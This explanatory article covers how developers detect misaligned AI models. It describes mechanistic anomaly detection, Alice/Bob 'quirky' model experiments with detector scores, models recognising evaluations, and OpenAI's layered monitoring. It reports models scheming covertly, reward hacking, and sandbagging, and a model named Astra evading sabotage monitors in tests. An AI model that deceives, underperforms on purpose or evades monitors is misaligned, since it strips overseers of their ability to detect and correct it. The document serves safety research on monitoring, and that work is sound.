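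Agents also often leave a written record of their reasoning, because many models produce a chain of thought, the text they write while working through a problem. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, including their raw chains of thought. METR used AI to help read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and still had doubts about that AI's reliability. Even so, investigators of a human break-in rarely have a comparable record.

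### Ordinary outputs produced for unusual reasons

Developers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu, proposes using this access. A mechanistic anomaly detector looks for outputs that the model produced for unusual reasons, even if the outputs themselves look ordinary.

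Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In every training example where a diamond appears on camera, the real diamond is there. Later, the model predicts that a diamond will still appear after a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake. The prediction looks normal, but the usual reason for it, that nothing has disturbed the diamond, no longer holds. The picture now stays the same because the thief made the fake look like the original.

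This differs from asking whether an input looks unusual. A model may process an ordinary input in a strange way, or a strange input in its usual way. To make the idea more precise, let f(x) be some number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. For a new input x*, the detector asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f over the training inputs

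the normal reasons can explain. If they leave much of it unexplained, the detector raises an alarm.

The designer may not know which reasons are bad, but may be confident that they account for at most a small share ε of the training cases (ε here is not a perturbation budget). ARC proposes considering every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the training cases, since any of them might be the complete set of good reasons. If even one of these sets fails to explain the new case, the detector treats the case as suspicious.

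For example, suppose three separate reasons explain 97%, 2% and 1% of the training cases. If ε is 1.5%, a set can omit only the 1% reason, so only that reason raises an alarm. If ε is 2.5%, a set can omit either of the two rarer reasons, so both raise an alarm. If the 2% reason is tampering, the detector raises no alarm for it at the first setting. Bad examples in the training data can therefore still defeat the detector, but the designer has to state how many it can tolerate.

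New behaviour is a more serious source of false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defence against a thief would also keep it on camera for an unusual reason. ARC suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is safe, whereas if the thief has tampered with both, they look normal for some other reason. A detector might tell these cases apart by looking for the earliest cause that the two readings normally share. ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

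Mechanistic anomaly detection might also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. In ARC's example, a model predicts videos accurately during training so that its developers will keep it, then gives false answers once deployed. A detector might detect that the model's answers now depend on its strategy instead of on what it believes will happen, even if the false answers look plausible.

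However, the detector would flag only the change. The model's hidden motive was already present during training, so the detector would treat it as normal as long as the model kept giving honest answers. The detector might also flag the change too late. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that in some high-stakes situations a shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody might be able to judge the flagged case.

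The proposal depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not yet have, and on finding explanations inside large networks, which ARC thought might be impossible. Filan (2023), in an interview with Xu, lists relating these anomalies to bad behaviour among the core problems. Christiano and colleagues later proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can recognise every backdoor trigger in general circuits.

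### Experiments on models trained to make mistakes

Researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea that look for unusual activations without trying to explain them. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer, so a wrong answer was not a dependable sign that the model was using it. The group tried to detect when the model was following Bob's rule and reported strong results.

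That test may have been too easy. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, point out that every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well simply by noticing that the name was missing. They designed a harder version:

1. They chose 16 names to play Alice's part and 16 to play Bob's, and trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to respond accordingly.
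2. They gave the detectors a trusted set that contained only easy questions and only four of the Alice-type names.
3. They tested the detectors on hard questions with the other twelve names of each type, so that both the normal and the abnormal examples contained unfamiliar names.

With more names, detection became harder or no easier on every set of questions except one. The table shows the AUROC for separating the two modes. "Average" covers all the detectors the researchers tried, and "best" is the highest score any of them achieved.

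| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | – | – |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.642 | – | – |

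The dashes mark tasks on which Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn to do so on the city populations task, but the average detector did no better than guessing. The science result is hard to interpret because the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A useful detector should tolerate harmless changes between easy and hard questions, but this change in the answers was extreme and unintended.

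The "best" columns overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because finding the best detector requires knowing which test examples are abnormal. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.513 when applied to Mistral's activations and 0.957 when applied to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. An operator with no examples of misbehaviour would have had little basis for choosing the estimates over the activations.

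Averaged across tasks, the best detector trained only on trusted examples scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A detector that could also learn from the unlabelled test examples scored 0.936 and 0.791. The researchers compare the second setting to one in which a developer collects bad cases as they arise and gradually improves the detector. That setting is less relevant when the first failure could be disastrous.

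When Alice and Bob would give the same answer to a question, a monitor that saw only the answers could not have separated the two modes. The strongest Mistral detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 on questions where their answers would differ. But the detector may have picked up the model's internal distinction between the two kinds of name instead of the faulty reasoning. The new names make this less likely than in the original test, but don't rule it out.

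Combining detectors may help less than hoped. The results of two detectors that used Mistral's activations correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to fail in the same places. Detectors based on each part's effect on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply joining the two types of measurement did not improve performance.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones. The models in their tests were not trying to avoid detection, so in that respect the results resemble tests against a zero-knowledge attacker. Several of the detectors also use Mahalanobis distance, which failed against adaptive attacks on images.

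A more targeted monitor may do better when developers know what to look for. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, meaning they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. The company built probes, small classifiers that read activations, to detect this signal as the model works. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so independent tests would be valuable. A probe that catches one known kind of misbehaviour may also miss other kinds.

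### When models recognise a test

Testing a copy offline is less of an advantage if the model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a study of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A new training method cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But, as The Decoder reported, the models showed signs of knowing that they were being tested, which cast doubt on the improvement. The study also found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly.

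A test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks that it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the developers will measure a rate of 0.29%, about a seventh of the rate in real use.

Models do not always say when they recognise a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Some descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so.

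The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Their case studies are good evidence that a model can recognize a test without saying so, although they don't establish how common this is. They also illustrate an advantage that a developer has over someone defending against a human attacker, because the researchers found something inside the model that it had not said.

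OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show about behaviour in other situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses the same issue and combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Simulated deployment reverses the usual roles, because the model is now the detector and the developer wants the test inputs to look ordinary. The same statistical limit on detection applies, so the more closely the tests match real tasks, the less reliably the model can recognise them. Building tests from records of real work should make them more realistic, but a simulated tool or an out-of-date file may still reveal the test.

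Artificial tests can also mislead in the other direction. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US policy institute CSIS, notes that many of the most worrying examples of misbehaviour come from controlled experiments. Researchers give a model a goal and then add conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to escape oversight. The results show what a model can do under those conditions, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

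### What developers monitor

Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company released to a limited group of staff. The model then failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. A trajectory is the full series of steps an agent takes on a task, and monitoring all of it can reveal a problem that no single step would show.

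OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the monitoring system that the company uses internally, which has several layers:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes that read the model's activations |
| 1 | Another model, which reviews the agent's work |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Final response | People |

OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has red-teamers look for weaknesses. It also addresses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitor.

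According to the *Safety overview*, OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools for outside users, which takes a significant amount of computing power.

A model that reviews another model's work can read the instructions, look at what the agent did and judge whether the action was allowed, even if agents do the same thing every day. But it may overlook harm that nobody has described to it. Anomaly detectors can help find such harm because they don't need a description of it. Users' responses can also help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model studies these responses to find and diagnose misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated.

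False alarms remain a problem for monitors that use AI. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40% of their alarms were genuine, with some 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The auditors also caught 71–81% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but all of those cases were synthetic.

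### What monitoring has caught, and what it may miss

Monitoring has already been useful against models that make little effort to hide their misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that when OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents in early 2026, it found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise and used them to improve its safeguards. Monitoring can work even on a harmful model if the model is careless, or knows that a monitor exists but not what it measures. Typicality monitors can catch some of these cases too, since an agent that knows only part of what a monitor measures may correct one unusual feature and leave another.

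The evidence is less reassuring for a capable model that does try to evade its monitors. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Those monitors could read the chain of thought, so a monitor that checked only whether the model's actions looked normal would probably be easier to evade.

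These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what it can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning in apparently unrelated text, and thinks this may largely limit the risk to tasks that need less reasoning.

Lower visibility also makes other results harder to interpret. In the simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, which is plausible, especially as Astra also respected security boundaries better in other tests. But the number of correct flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor detected 80% of cases for the first and 40% for the second,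 the second would receive half as many flags without behaving any better.

To separate these explanations, developers need to know how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. They cannot learn this by counting alarms, because missed cases do not appear in the monitor's logs. Testers can plant cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor finds, but the result applies only to misbehaviour similar to the planted cases. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its latest monitor had performed perfectly on one test involving sabotaged code, but that the company could not yet confidently measure the miss rate in open-ended real use.

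Developers therefore also use protections that do not depend on recognising bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside alignment training, safeguards that block certain actions, and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach). An agent without access to a company's payment system cannot send money from it, however ordinary its request looks.
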